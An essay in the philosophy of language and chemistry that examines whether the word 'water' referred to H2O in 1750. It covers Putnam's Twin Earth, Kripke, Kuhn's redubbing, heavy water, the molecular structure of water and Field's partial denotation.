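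Kripke thinks that names of natural kinds work like "Hesperus". Iron pyrites, or fool's gold, looks like gold to the untrained eye but isn't gold. If the world's gold mines had contained only pyrites, Kripke thinks we should say that they held something other than gold, whatever the miners called it, and not that gold was a compound. Given that gold is the element with atomic number 79, nothing without that number could have been gold.

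Putnam states the corresponding claim about water by contrasting two rules, which differ only in their last few words:

- For every possible world *W* and every *x* in *W*: *x* is water if and only if *x* is sameL as the stuff we call "this" *in W*.
- For every possible world *W* and every *x* in *W*: *x* is water if and only if *x* is sameL as the stuff we call "this" *in the actual world*.

If we used "water" by the rule that ends "in *W*", XYZ would be water in a world where it filled our glasses. Putnam and Kripke hold that we use the word by the other rule, so people in such a world would have XYZ but no water.

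Kripke concludes from this that "water is H2O" is necessarily true if it is true. *Theoretical identities may not be necessary* sets out his argument in order to question it. "Water" and "H2O" are both rigid, meaning that each refers to the same thing in every possible world. So if they refer to the same thing in the actual world, they do so in every possible world. Yet nobody could have discovered that water is H2O by thinking about the word, and it took chemists most of a century of experiments. Philosophers had generally assumed that we can know any necessary truth without experience, and Kripke's examples persuaded many of them to give that up. Putnam wrote in 1973 that water not being H2O "is conceivable but it isn't possible". We can imagine evidence that would convince us that chemists had made a mistake about water, but this does not show that water could have been something else.

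Nathan Salmon denies that a theory of how words refer can establish a result like this by itself. Putnam's rule, for example, requires water in another world to be the same liquid as the water here, but it doesn't imply that two samples in different worlds must have the same composition to be the same liquid. That is a claim about substances, and it needs a separate defense because reflecting on how we use "water" can't establish it.

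The claim that water is necessarily H2O is also separate from the claim that "water" already referred to H2O in 1750. Oscar and Lavoisier both lived in the actual world, so their word could have kept the same reference even if water were not necessarily H2O.

### Aristotle and Lavoisier

The view is attractive mainly because it explains how people with very different theories of water can disagree. Aristotle thought water was an element, and Lavoisier thought it was a compound. If each man's word had applied to whatever fitted his own theory, Aristotle would have been talking about a cold, wet element and Lavoisier about a combination of two gases, so Lavoisier's experiments with a gun barrel could not have shown Aristotle to be wrong. If both words applied to the liquid in the rivers, the two men contradicted each other and Lavoisier was right.

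This was close to Putnam's original motive. Ian Hacking's *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same as Kripke's* (2007) traces that motive to arguments of the early 1960s, when Putnam insisted, against Paul Feyerabend and others, that people can learn radically new things about acids and still be talking about acids. Kripke, by contrast, was mainly interested in necessity.

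If Putnam is right, Piantadosi and Hill are wrong to say that the discoverers "revised their reference", unless they mean only that people found a new way to pick out the same stuff.

The evidence from Aristotle is mixed. He reports collecting the vapour from heated seawater and heated wine, and he calls both resulting liquids water. The historian G. E. R. Lloyd, quoted in Jacob McDowell's *Externalism without Essentialism* (2025), thinks that anyone who simply accuses Aristotle of a mistake here is importing a modern idea of pure substances. Perhaps Aristotle never meant to sort liquids by composition. But the liquid from the wine would have contained only a little alcohol, and Putnam allows for impurities, so he could still count it as water. To test Putnam's account properly, we would need to know what Aristotle would have said about a liquid that looked like water but contained none,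 once somebody had shown him how differently it behaved.

### The same what?

A glass of tap water holds a liquid, a compound, a drink, a weak solution of minerals and a mixture of several sorts of molecule. When the woman points to it and says that "water" is for anything that is the same as this, she has to be pointing to the contents *as* one of these things and not another, or it is unclear what counts as the same. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny named it in the 1980s, but John Dupré had already raised the difficulty for plants and animals, where a single specimen belongs to a species, a genus and a family.

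The same trouble arises for proper names. Kripke discusses Peter Geach's suggestion that someone who names a person by pointing must have a general term such as "man" in mind, since otherwise the name might attach to the person's nose. Kripke replies that the general term could be false of the thing named. Lot could have named his guests while taking them for men, even though they were angels. So a general term can help determine what someone is pointing at without being guaranteed to be true of it.

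Hacking thinks Putnam avoided the qua problem from the beginning. The woman says "this *liquid*", which excludes the glass and the drink's price, and the samples must agree in *important* properties, which excludes most other candidates. But Putnam also says that importance depends on our interests. Hacking's example is aqua regia, a mixture of nitric acid with three or four times as much hydrochloric acid, which dissolves gold although neither acid can do so alone. Alchemists cared about this property, so for them any mixture that dissolved gold was the same liquid, and the exact proportions did not matter much. Putnam accepts similar consequences for water. In one context the word may cover only the chemically pure substance, and in another it may cover the contents of Lake Michigan. Someone using XYZ as water may sometimes call it water.

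This is a sensible answer to the qua problem, but it casts doubt on the premise about Oscar. He wanted water for drinking, cooking and washing, and XYZ would have served all three purposes, so if interests decide which properties count, it is unclear why composition counted for him. In a 1983 essay, Putnam answered that we had long intended to call a liquid water only if it had the same composition as the standard examples, even before we knew what that composition was. This is quite believable of an apothecary in 1750, who spent his days separating and recombining substances, but it is more of a guess about his customers, and present-day speakers' judgements do not clearly support that guess.

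Chemists may not have put composition first either. Kuhn points out that in 1750 they considered being liquid essential to water, whereas H2O can also be a solid or a gas. Needham argues that water varies so much at the molecular level that we can see it as one kind only by starting from the substance in bulk, and he uses thermodynamics to determine when two samples are the same substance. If he is right, "water" might still have had the same reference in 1750 as now, but hidden structure would not have kept it the same. Isotopes also raise the question of what counts as the same substance, as Joseph LaPorte has stressed in the case of heavy water. Putnam later said that whether iron made of a single isotope is the same substance as ordinary iron may depend on our interests, and he acknowledged that Kripke hates this sort of talk.

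### Could there be such a liquid?

Thomas Kuhn (1990), in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, objects that Putnam's space travellers would send home the wrong report. Their report should begin "Back to the drawing board!" rather than discuss the meaning of a word, because modern chemistry rules out a liquid like XYZ, with very nearly the properties of water but a long, complicated formula. For example, molecules that large would be too heavy to evaporate at ordinary temperatures, so XYZ could not fall as rain. Finding such a liquid would show that the theory that gives "H2O" its meaning was badly wrong, and nobody could then be sure what "H2O" referred to.

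The philosopher of physics Erik Curiel goes further in *Why Rigid Designation Cannot Stand on Scientific Ground* (2014), arguing that scientific terms for kinds have a definite meaning only within a fixed scientific framework. In a passage that McDowell quotes, Curiel lists properties of water that quantum chemistry allows us to calculate from its molecular make-up, including its specific heats, viscosity, electrical resistance, transparency and refractive index. Curiel says the links are so tight that if some other substance shared all these properties, quantum mechanics would be wrong.

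A philosopher who is willing to consider worlds with different laws of nature can set this problem aside, and Kripke probably could. It is more awkward for Putnam, who described Twin Earth as a planet in our own galaxy and increasingly relied on that description.

By 1980 Putnam had decided that it was "far too strong" to call "water is H2O" true in all possible worlds. If water in some world occurred only as larger molecules with the same two-to-one ratio of hydrogen to oxygen, he thought, we would still call it water. Hacking is not much impressed by this example, since Kripke could restate the necessary truth in terms of the ratio. In 1990 Putnam went further and wrote that it "makes no sense at all" to ask what is necessary and sufficient for being water in every possible world. He now said that two samples are the same substance if and only if they obey the same laws of nature. In our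 universe, we can use composition as the test because differences in composition explain why different substances obey different laws, but we have no test for an imagined universe with other laws. He thought essences come from the way we use our words and are not "built into the world".

Putnam did not withdraw the Twin Earth thought experiment. Hacking points out that it never needed possible worlds, since distant planets in the actual universe would serve equally well. He adds that one could delete the pages on rigidity and necessity from the 1975 paper without affecting any of Putnam's later views. On this reading, Putnam gave up the claim that "water is H2O" is necessary but still held that the reference of "water" had stayed the same.

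### What Putnam loses without essences

McDowell thinks Putnam could not keep this view. Putnam presents Twin Earth as something we might actually discover. If we did, we would find two liquids that obey the same everyday laws but differ in composition. Putnam treated composition as important because it explains why substances behave differently, but here it would explain no such difference. The discovery would therefore remove chemists' grounds for saying that XYZ isn't water, which is what Putnam expects them to say. Kripke could appeal to an essence that water has regardless of what we find useful, but Putnam had renounced such essences.

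McDowell is inclined to say that there might be no fact of the matter about whether XYZ would be water. He borrows an example from J. L. Austin. If a bird we have carefully identified as a goldfinch suddenly explodes, or quotes Virginia Woolf, we don't know what to say, and we don't say we were wrong to call it a goldfinch.

McDowell also argues that Putnam cannot guarantee that Aristotle and Lavoisier referred to the same stuff. That guarantee requires one general relation of being the same substance, and Putnam himself said that he needed "a notion of substance-identity, not a series of notions". McDowell, again drawing on Curiel, thinks the sciences provide only a series. In the theory of fluid flow, anything with the same values for quantities such as viscosity is the same fluid, and ice and steam are not the same fluid as liquid water. In elementary chemistry, all three are the same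 substance. In the physics of quarks and electrons, it is hard even to formulate the question. Once interests decide which classification matters, and the interests of 1750 may not have been ours, nothing ensures that the word referred to the same thing then as it does now. McDowell does not recommend going back to Kripke, because he thinks the overlapping classifications scientists use do not support essences of Kripke's kind either.

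Putnam has a fairly good reply to the argument about Twin Earth, which is to make XYZ a less perfect match for water. The story set in 1750 only requires a liquid that Oscar, who had no refractometer, couldn't tell from water. Putnam's own example of aluminium and molybdenum is similar. He supposes that only an expert can tell pans of the two metals apart, so a layman's word for one could easily have applied to the other. But any metallurgist could distinguish them, so the example doesn't conflict with chemistry. Kripke mentions pairs of real elements that closely resemble each other. With an imperfect XYZ, chemists would find differences in behaviour and explain them by composition, so they would still have their reason for saying that it wasn't water. Oscar could see some of the differences too if someone showed him, as Archimedes could with the false gold.

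Apart from heavy water, it is hard to think of a real liquid that a thirsty person would mistake for water for a week, so the example for "water" may have to stay imaginary. But the premise it supports is about how we use words for kinds, and gold and pyrites are a real example that supports the same premise.

Putnam would do better to defend his historical claim for water in particular and give up the guarantee. He then needs only the relations of sameness that people might plausibly have had in mind to agree about the samples they called "water", not a single relation that serves every science. Curiel's point that water's properties are tightly connected helps him here. If no other liquid on Earth flows, boils, freezes and dissolves things just as water does, then someone who sorts liquids carefully by behaviour will group them the same way as someone who sorts them by composition, though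 the two will disagree about ice and steam. Particle physics doesn't classify things as water or not water, so it gives no competing answer. Aristotle and Lavoisier could therefore both have been referring to what was in the river, even if they might have disagreed about an icicle. This defence depends on what water turned out to be like, and it would not work for jade.

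## The view that the reference of "water" changed or was decided

In "Dubbing and Redubbing", Thomas Kuhn argues that chemists in 1750 took being liquid to be part of what made something water, so we cannot use the formula H2O, which also covers ice and steam, to determine what their word applied to. If he is right, Piantadosi and Hill's remark that the discoverers "revised their reference" could be literally true, at least of the chemists.

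### Liquids, solids and airs

Kuhn says that in 1750 the main divisions between chemical kinds were still roughly those between solids, liquids and gases. Some chemists used "water" for liquids in general. In the 1780s Lavoisier and his allies redrew the divisions so that one substance could exist in all three states. Kuhn thinks that without this change nobody could have concluded that a liquid was a compound of two gases.

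Kuhn's claim is too strong as a description of all eighteenth-century chemistry. Goldsmiths had been melting gold for thousands of years, and nobody thought it stopped being gold when it melted. Geoffroy's table sorted substances by what they combined with, not by whether they were solid or liquid. Kuhn has a better case for water, because of the Aristotelian idea that heat turns it into air.

Kuhn also limits his claim in a note. He writes that the "water" of everyday life has behaved much like "gold" throughout history, and that he objects to what Putnam says about the word as scientists and philosophers used it. He grants that modern chemists can describe what people called water in 1750, and what most people still call water, as H2O in liquid form, which excludes ice. In more detail, it is closely packed H2O particles moving rapidly past one another. So Oscar's word may have kept its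 reference even if the chemists' word did not.

Even the chemists seem to have added a use of "water" more than they replaced one. After Lavoisier they needed a broad sense that includes ice and steam, but they could keep the narrow one. Needham observes that in the narrow sense "water" works like "diamond", which names a substance in a particular form.

### Words that change together

Kuhn thinks chemists could not have reclassified water alone. If they had put it in the same class as ice and steam but still treated solid, liquid and gas as basic chemical divisions everywhere else, no workable chemistry could have resulted. In his view, the words of a science form a lexicon, a structured vocabulary in which words have meaning mainly through their relations to one another, so scientists have to change them in groups.

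His main example comes from Newton's physics. Newton's second law relates force, mass and acceleration, and his law of gravity relates the pull between two bodies to their masses and the distance between them:

- second law: *F* = *ma*
- law of gravity: *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

One student learns what "mass" means from Newton's second law, by applying a known force to a body and measuring how fast it speeds up. She then learns by observation that the law of gravity holds. Another student learns "mass" from the law of gravity, then learns by observation that the second law holds. Their training differs, but they agree about every body they measure. Then astronomers report that the moon is moving in a way the theory rules out. The first student can consider changing the law of gravity, but she can't give up the second law without losing the meaning she learned for "mass". The other student is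 in the opposite position. If both laws have to change, neither student can describe the new situation in the old vocabulary.

Kuhn calls the relation between an old vocabulary and a new one of this kind "incommensurability". In geometry, the side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. Two theories are incommensurable if no single language can express everything that the supporters of each want to say. Kuhn thinks a historian can still understand Aristotle by learning his vocabulary as people learn a foreign language, but some sentences in it will have no exact translation. Aristotle's "motion", for example, includes every change from one condition to another, and no modern English word applies to exactly the same changes.

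The chemists' "water" shows how a translation can fail. Suppose a chemist of 1750 writes that steam is a different substance from water. If we translate his "water" as "H2O", he has made a simple mistake. If we translate it as "liquid H2O", he has said only that steam isn't liquid, which is trivially true. Neither translation conveys what he meant, which is that boiling turns one chemical kind into another. We can explain his meaning only by describing how he classified substances, which goes beyond translating his sentence.

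On Putnam's and Kripke's account, a community attaches a word to some samples and later speakers inherit the connection. Kuhn accepts this for proper names and, very nearly, for "gold". But he thinks that in a scientific revolution people choose new standard samples and group them differently. He calls this redubbing, and on his view a kind term can be rigid only between one redubbing and the next.

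Kuukkanen (2010), in *Kuhn on Essentialism and the Causal Theory of Reference*, defends this view and connects it to how people learn words. One introduction is enough to teach someone who Richard Boyd is, but to learn "swan", a child has to see several swans and also some geese, so that she learns which birds the word doesn't cover. If that is how we learn kind terms, the contrasts matter as much as the samples. Two pupils may be shown the same glass of water, but the one who is told that ice and steam are other things will use the word "water" more narrowly than the one who is told that they are forms of water.

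Kuhn's clearest example of redubbing is "planet". Before Copernicus, astronomers counted the sun and the moon as planets but not the Earth. In his last interview, which Kuukkanen quotes, Kuhn said that one can trace Mars through the Copernican revolution but not "planets", because the planets were a different collection afterwards.

He is right about "planet", but the example also shows how the two sides could disagree. Both could use the name "Mars" and argue about whether Mars goes around the Earth or the sun. In the case of water, the two sides could point to a sample. Cavendish and Lavoisier agreed that the dew on the glass was water but disagreed about whether it was a compound, and they did not first have to agree on whether icicles counted as water.

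### Ice and the word "is"

Part of the trouble with ice comes from the "is" in "water is H2O". Mark Johnston has argued that if this "is" means identity, it leads to the absurd conclusion that water is ice. Ice is related to H2O just as water is, so if water is identical to H2O, ice is too, and water and ice are identical to each other. *Is there a Puzzle about Water?* tries to avoid this conclusion while keeping the claim that water is identical to H2O.

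One way out is to give up the identity. Alexander Bird, whom Kuukkanen cites, suggests that Putnam needs to claim only that water consists of H2O. Soames, in *Is H20 a Liquid*, reads the sentence as a general statement about samples, which we can write like this:

- For every *x*: if *x* is water, then *x* is H2O.

"Ice is H2O" has the same form as "water is H2O," but the two statements don't imply that water is ice, just as "cats are mammals" and "dogs are mammals" don't imply that cats are dogs.

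Kuukkanen points out that Kuhn never seems to have questioned this conditional, that if something is water, it is H2O. Kuhn even assumes it when he complains that XYZ would overturn chemistry. He doubts the converse, that anything which is H2O is water. But Putnam needs only the claim that all water is H2O to show that Oscar's word did not apply to XYZ. So even if the argument from ice and steam succeeded completely, XYZ would still not be water.

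Putnam's original definition is even consistent with Kuhn's view of ice, since it uses the relation "same *liquid*". Kuhn thinks this kind of answer brings back the problem of deciding which of a substance's many properties define it, which Putnam's theory was supposed to make unnecessary. If something has to be both H2O and liquid to be water, he asks, why stop at two properties? He also asks about water at its critical point, the temperature and pressure at which liquid and vapour become indistinguishable. And he denies that the familiar properties are any less necessary than the theoretical ones, because chemists can in principle calculate many of them from the theory, as Curiel also stressed. If gold looked blue to normal observers in normal light, Kuhn says, its atomic number would not be 79.

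However, a single general term is far from a definition. LaPorte's *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004) gives a parallel from biology. In 1905 Henry Fairfield Osborn published "Tyrannosaurus rex" as the name of the species to which a certain fossil belonged. The word "species" kept the name from applying to dinosaurs or animals in general, but Osborn did not have to define the species. The word "liquid" in Putnam's "this liquid" likewise limits what is being named without defining it.

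Putnam later came to treat identity as relative to a sort, which gave him another answer. On this view, an icicle and the puddle beneath it are the same substance but not the same liquid, because the icicle isn't a liquid. When a chemist says that water is H2O, the relevant sort is substance, so ice counts as water. This explains how "ice is water" can be true in one conversation and odd in another. It leaves open which sort a speaker in 1750 had in mind, and Kuhn would add that chemists before and after Lavoisier disagreed about what counts as the same substance.

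### Deuterium Earth

LaPorte accepts the broad outline of Putnam's theory of reference, including the role of samples, but rejects the conclusion that scientists merely discover what old words had referred to all along. For example, he thinks biologists made "whales are mammals, not fish" true by stipulation, by changing how the words were used. On the usual account, they discovered that people who called whales fish were wrong. When scientists investigate the samples behind an old word, they often find that the samples belong to several kinds, any of which the word might have named. They choose one, which LaPorte calls refining the use of the word, and later generations describe the choice as a discovery.

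His example for "water" reverses the Twin Earth case. Scientists leave Earth before anyone knows about isotopes and land on a planet whose rivers and lakes are full of D2O, or heavy water. It looks like water, but fish from Earth soon die in it. The travellers notice this and other differences and conclude that it is a different substance. Meanwhile, chemists on Earth discover isotopes and decide that deuterium is hydrogen and that heavy water is water.

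LaPorte thinks the travellers have not made a mistake. Both groups applied the same word sensibly to a case that its earlier users had never considered. If he is right, the word in 1750 neither included nor excluded D2O, and chemists settled the matter by a decision that could have gone the other way. Heavy water exists, unlike XYZ, so nobody can object that the example is chemically impossible.

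Massimi (2012), in *Dwatery ocean*, replies that the travellers' choice was never a serious option for chemists on Earth. She uses "dwater" for D2O regarded as something other than water, and "heavy water" for D2O regarded as a kind of water. She argues that nobody on Earth had a sample of dwater to name. Deuterium is so rare in natural water that producers have to process at least 8,000 units of ordinary water for each unit of reactor-grade heavy water. Chemists therefore encountered D2O as something they had concentrated out of water. Massimi grants that a rare substance can still be a separate kind, and that one could conceivably count isotopic varieties as separate substances. Her argument explains well why chemists counted D2O as water, but LaPorte can still say that doing so was a choice.

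Her other objection is about induction. Natural kind terms are useful partly because they support predictions. After seeing several pieces of copper conduct electricity, we expect the next one to do so too. The word "grue", invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, does not support predictions in this way. An object is grue if people examine it before some future date and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but nobody expects emeralds first examined after that date to be blue. Massimi argues that "dwater" has a similar problem unless its users tie it to D2O content. But doing that, she says, brings back Putnam's assumption that composition fixes reference.

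LaPorte can accept this without conceding much. The travellers can point to a lake, name the substance in it "dwater", and let composition determine what else the word covers. The new word would then support predictions, since D2O has its own freezing point and kills fish whatever anyone calls it. But this doesn't settle the original question of whether the *old* word "water" already included D2O. Massimi herself thinks LaPorte's view works better in biology, where rival schools do classify species differently.

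### What Lavoisier meant by "hydrogen"

Hendry (2006), in *Elements, Compounds, and Other Chemical Kinds*, denies that earlier use was as undecided as LaPorte supposes, beginning with the names of elements. Lavoisier's official rule was to treat a substance as simple until someone broke it down. But Hendry argues that Lavoisier's practice also assumed that an element survives in a compound and helps to explain how the compound behaves. Lavoisier explained the properties of acids by the oxygen in them, which makes sense only on that assumption.

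Hendry then argues that nuclear charge is the property of atoms that fits this idea. An atom keeps its nuclear charge through every chemical reaction, and the charge largely determines how its electrons are arranged and therefore how it reacts. An atom also keeps its weight, but weight usually makes very little difference to how it reacts. Hendry concludes that Lavoisier's word "hydrogen" already applied to all atoms with a nuclear charge of 1, including deuterium, though Lavoisier did not know about nuclei. His ways of preparing the gas would have collected both isotopes.

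The dead fish look like a counterexample, since heavy water slows various metabolic processes by a factor of six or seven, which shows that weight sometimes matters a lot. Hendry replies that hydrogen is "a monster, not a paradigm", because its atoms are so light that one extra neutron roughly doubles their weight. Chlorine atoms are much heavier, and replacing the common isotope of chlorine with the heavier one slows reactions by a factor of only about 1.01. Lavoisier wanted one notion of element that would work for every element, and across the elements charge matters far more than weight.

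Later chemists found the question hard. In 1923, before anyone had discovered deuterium, their international union proposed to define elements by nuclear charge, which led to a long debate. Some chemists thought that nuclear charge was a matter for physicists. After the discovery of deuterium, Ida Noddack argued that the two isotopes of hydrogen cannot be chemically identical, because electrolysis separates them. She proposed a system of some 260 "isotope-elements". LaPorte could cite her as a competent chemist who would have decided differently. Hendry could answer that people often argue about questions that already have an answer, and that her system would have meant rebuilding the periodic table from the beginning.

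Hendry's argument is convincing for "hydrogen". Extending it to "water" requires assuming that chemists name compounds with the same interests in mind as when they name elements, which is plausible enough. But people used "water" for centuries before this kind of chemistry existed, and Hendry acknowledges that his argument depends on intentions characteristic of chemists. Oscar wanted something to drink, and he could not have lived on heavy water (D2O). So "water" as a chemist used it in 1800 probably did apply to D2O, but LaPorte is probably right that Oscar's use of the word left open whether it applied.

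### One formula, many structures

So far both sides have talked as if "H2O" described one thing that all samples of water share at the molecular level, but philosophers of chemistry disagree about whether it does.

A formula of this kind, taken strictly, gives only the proportions of the elements. Ethanol and methoxymethane molecules both contain two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, but the atoms are connected differently, so ethanol boils at 78 degrees Celsius and methoxymethane at about minus 25. Chemists call such compounds isomers. Häggqvist and Wikforss use a similar example to argue that "H2O" describes composition and not structure. Hoefer and Martí (2018), in *Water has a microstructural essence after all*, reply that water has no isomers, so the formula isn't ambiguous. They add that having two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom is a structural property of a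 molecule, even though it leaves out the angles between its bonds.

Liquid water raises a harder problem, because its molecules keep splitting into ions and joining into clusters. Joyce Havstad points out in *Messy Chemical Kinds* that these ions and clusters cause some of water's most distinctive behaviour. Water conducts electricity because of its ions, and turning it into steam takes a surprising amount of heat because the heat has to break the bonds between neighbouring molecules. The proportions of ions and clusters vary with temperature and pressure, and the molecules in ice are arranged differently again, so it is unclear which of these arrangements is *the* structure of water.

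Needham's thermodynamic approach avoids this question. One of his tools, as Seifert (2025) describes in *Why Water May Not Be a Natural Kind After All*, is a rule due to the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs:

- *F* = *C* − *P* + 2

*C* is the number of independent substances in a container. *P* is the number of phases, such as solid, liquid and vapour, present together. *F* is the number of conditions, such as temperature and pressure, that an experimenter can vary independently without losing a phase. For a single substance in three phases, *F* = 1 − 3 + 2 = 0. Ice, liquid water and water vapour can therefore coexist in equilibrium at only one temperature and pressure, called the triple point. For water, these are 0.01 degrees Celsius and about six thousandths of normal atmospheric pressure. An experimenter can use the rule to count substances without knowing anything about molecules.

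Thermodynamic tests can disagree, though, about whether water is one substance. Water molecules come in two varieties, orthowater and parawater, which differ in whether the spins of their two hydrogen nuclei point the same way. Hoefer and Martí report that all water is one substance by the phase rule. Orthowater and parawater are two substances by another test, which is whether entropy rises when two samples mix. Massimi notes that Needham's approach would also make heavy water a separate substance from ordinary water. A philosopher who prefers thermodynamic tests still has to choose among them, just as someone who starts from molecules has to decide which molecular differences count.

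Hendry accepts that water is a bulk substance with a complicated internal structure, but he thinks its relation to H2O molecules is still what makes it water. He considers treating the ions as impurities, but this would have the odd consequence that the conductivity chemists measure in pure water belongs to a solution of ions and not to water. The clusters cannot be impurities either, because they have a structure like that of ice, and water does not become a different substance when it freezes.

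Hendry's solution is to distinguish components, which persist in the thing they make up, from ingredients, which may not. Eggs are ingredients of a cake, but they do not survive in it as eggs. He proposes that water is the substance that forms when H2O molecules come together and interact spontaneously. Some of the molecules survive in the liquid and others are used up.

Hendry also requires the hydrogen and oxygen to survive as components, which they do as long as their nuclei survive. This condition excludes neon, which isn't water but could in theory form spontaneously from H2O if the two hydrogen nuclei in a molecule fused with the oxygen nucleus. He counts a single H2O molecule as water, whereas Needham and the philosopher Jaap van Brakel count only larger quantities, since a single molecule has no boiling point. Hendry's reason is that we can ask how much of a human body is water without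 asking whether that water would boil or freeze where it is.

Hendry admits that his account may be too broad, because it sets no limit on how many molecules have to survive. In practice nearly all of them do. Hoefer and Martí put ions and non-standard molecules together at less than 0.03 per cent of pure water. That figure seems to leave out molecules with the heavier isotopes of oxygen, which bring the total to nearly 0.3 per cent, but the ordinary molecule is still by far the most common.

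Havstad doesn't think such complications rule out an account based on molecules. She objects to the idea that the account is simple, and to philosophers who generalise from elements to the rest of chemistry. She agrees with Hendry that atomic number determines what is gold, but no single property does this for all compounds, and proteins and mixtures such as concrete are even harder cases than water.

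In *Water is not H2O*, Michael Weisberg doubts whether chemists could tell us what the ordinary word "water" stands for, even if they agreed about molecules. Chemists often mean different things by a kind term in different contexts, and they use a complex set of more exact terms when they want to avoid ambiguity. No single one of those terms corresponds to the everyday "water". If Weisberg is right, we can't find the extension of Oscar's word by looking up the chemists' kind, because there are several kinds to choose from.

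Seifert goes further and questions whether water is a natural kind at all. Matter has to be stable to count as a substance, and chemists define stability relative to conditions that they choose. In 1982 they changed the standard pressure from 101,325 pascals to 100,000. Seifert concludes that membership of the kind depends partly on human decisions. This inference seems hasty, because whether water is stable at a given temperature and pressure does not depend on which pressure chemists list as standard. Similarly, surveyors choose to measure heights from sea level, but their choice doesn't affect how far a mountain rises above the sea.

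Water has no single microstructure in the sense of one arrangement of molecules, but liquid water, ice and steam all form from H2O molecules, and XYZ does not. So Hendry's version of "water is H2O" supports Putnam's verdict about XYZ, provided that speakers cared about composition. It doesn't settle whether ordinary speakers counted ice or heavy water as water, or when water with something in it becomes a different drink.

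### Four candidates

A cup of tea is more than 99 per cent water, so impurities can't be the reason people don't call it water. Putnam once suggested that a sample counts as water if less than 20 per cent of it is something else. In a dispute that Massimi summarises, LaPorte replied that impurities make up 28 per cent of the Great Salt Lake in Utah. If we raise the limit enough to include the lake, we also have to count jellyfish, tomatoes and babies as water, because each contains a smaller proportion of other things than the lake does.

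The table lists four candidates for what "water" applied to in 1750. Putnam and Kripke reject the last, which is the rule that any liquid filling a planet's lakes is water on that planet.

| Candidate extension | Ice | Steam | Heavy water | Tea | XYZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid H2O | no | no | yes, if deuterium is hydrogen | yes, going by composition alone | no |
| H2O in any state | yes | yes | yes, if deuterium is hydrogen | yes, going by composition alone | no |
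| H2O in any state, common isotopes only | yes | yes | no | yes, going by composition alone | no |
| Whatever liquid fills the lakes | no | no | only where it fills the lakes | no | yes, on Twin Earth |

All four candidates classify the contents of a village well the same way. Ice, steam and tea were familiar in 1750, so what people said about them then is evidence for or against some of the rows, but nobody had ever had to say anything about pure heavy water or XYZ.

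## Words whose reference is only partly settled

In 1750 people could talk about water without deciding whether the word covered ice. If they never decided, liquid H2O and H2O in any state would fit what they said about equally well. It would then be arbitrary to insist that the word had stood for one of them all along, and even stranger to conclude that it stood for nothing. The philosopher Hartry Field described another possibility in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), using an example from physics. He thought that a word can have a looser relation to several things at once and later come to stand for just one of them.

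### Newton's "mass"

Newton's followers thought of mass as a single quantity. A body's mass multiplied by its velocity gives its momentum, and everyone who measures the mass gets the same result. In relativity, no single quantity does both jobs. Rest mass is the same for every observer, but multiplying it by velocity does not give the momentum. Relativistic mass does give the momentum, but it depends on how fast the body is moving relative to the observer. For a body with rest mass *m*₀ and speed *v*, where *c* is the speed of light:

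- relativistic mass: *m* = *m*₀ / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)
- momentum: *p* = *mv*

The Earth moves around the sun at about 30 kilometres per second. At that speed, its relativistic mass and rest mass differ by about five parts in a billion, so nobody in Newton's day could have noticed the difference. At 87 per cent of the speed of light, relativistic mass is about twice rest mass.

Newton's word "mass" could have referred to either relativistic mass or rest mass, and neither the samples that fixed its reference nor his beliefs settle which. Every body he weighed or pushed had both. He believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass, and that mass is the same for every observer, which is true only of rest mass. Physicists still disagree about the word. Textbooks have largely moved to rest mass, but Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, defends relativistic mass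 on the ground that mass measures resistance to acceleration, which increases as a particle approaches the speed of light.

Kuhn had used the same example to argue that the two theories are about different things. Norton's *Meaning spaces* quotes him as saying that the equations relativity yields at low speeds "are not Newton's Laws". Field agreed that "mass" had no single referent that survived the change, but he did not think Newton had been talking about something else, or about nothing. "The Earth has less mass than the sun" is true whichever quantity we take "mass" to refer to.

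Field therefore said that Newton's word partially denoted both quantities. An admissible assignment gives each word in a sentence one of the things it partially denotes, and the rules for truth are:

- A sentence is true if it is true on every admissible assignment.
- It is false if it is false on every admissible assignment.
- Otherwise it is neither true nor false.

Frost-Arnold and Beebe's *Confused Terms in Ordinary Language* illustrates the rules with a story about ants. Fred buys an ant colony, hears from the shop's owner that it contains one big ant, and names that ant Charley. In fact, there are two big ants. "Charley is an ant" is true because both of them are ants, and "Charley weighs over 100 kilograms" is false. If one is eating and the other isn't, "Charley is eating" is neither true nor false.

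By these rules, Newton's claim about momentum and his claim that mass is the same for every observer are each neither true nor false. But joining the two claims with "and" makes a false sentence, because one of them is false whichever quantity we assign to "mass". Partial denotation therefore lets us sort Newton's claims into those that are true, those that are false, and those that depend on a distinction he had no reason to draw, without making his theory as a whole true.

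Field's claim is also less sweeping than several other arguments about reference, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One of these is Putnam's later argument that reference is indeterminate because any theory has unintended interpretations. Field's argument needed only the history of one particular word.

### Rain, elements and ice

To apply the rules to "water" in 1750, take liquid H2O and H2O in any state as the two candidates.

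| Sentence | If "water" is liquid H2O | If "water" is H2O in any state | Field's verdict for 1750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water falls as rain | true | true | true |
| Water is an element | false | false | false |
| Water consists of hydrogen and oxygen | true | true | true |
| Ice is water | false | true | neither |
| Steam is not water | true | false | neither |

In 1750, "water is an element" was false, although many people believed it, and "water consists of hydrogen and oxygen" was true, although nobody had thought of it. So Lavoisier contradicted Aristotle whichever candidate we choose as the referent of "water".

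This verdict assumes that "element" was a clear word, which it wasn't. Field's rules cover such cases, because an assignment picks one candidate for every unsettled word in the sentence, but the result depends on which candidates we allow. Suppose "element" partially denoted both Aristotle's basic bodies and substances that nothing can break down. With two candidates each for "water" and "element", there are four assignments, and "water is an element" is false on all of them. If we also allow "substance that nobody has yet broken down", the sentence is true for 1750 on that reading, and so neither true nor false overall.

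Field calls it denotational refinement when a word comes to partially denote only some of the things it partially denoted before. In the broad sense of "water" that chemists adopted after Lavoisier, "ice is water" became true and "steam is not water" became false. In the narrow everyday sense, the first became false and the second true. The first three sentences in the table kept their truth values in both senses. The reference of "planet" did not simply narrow in this way, because the Earth had not been among its candidate referents.

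The discovery of water's composition did not by itself cause this refinement. A chemist could have accepted that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen and kept saying that ice was a different substance with the same ingredients.

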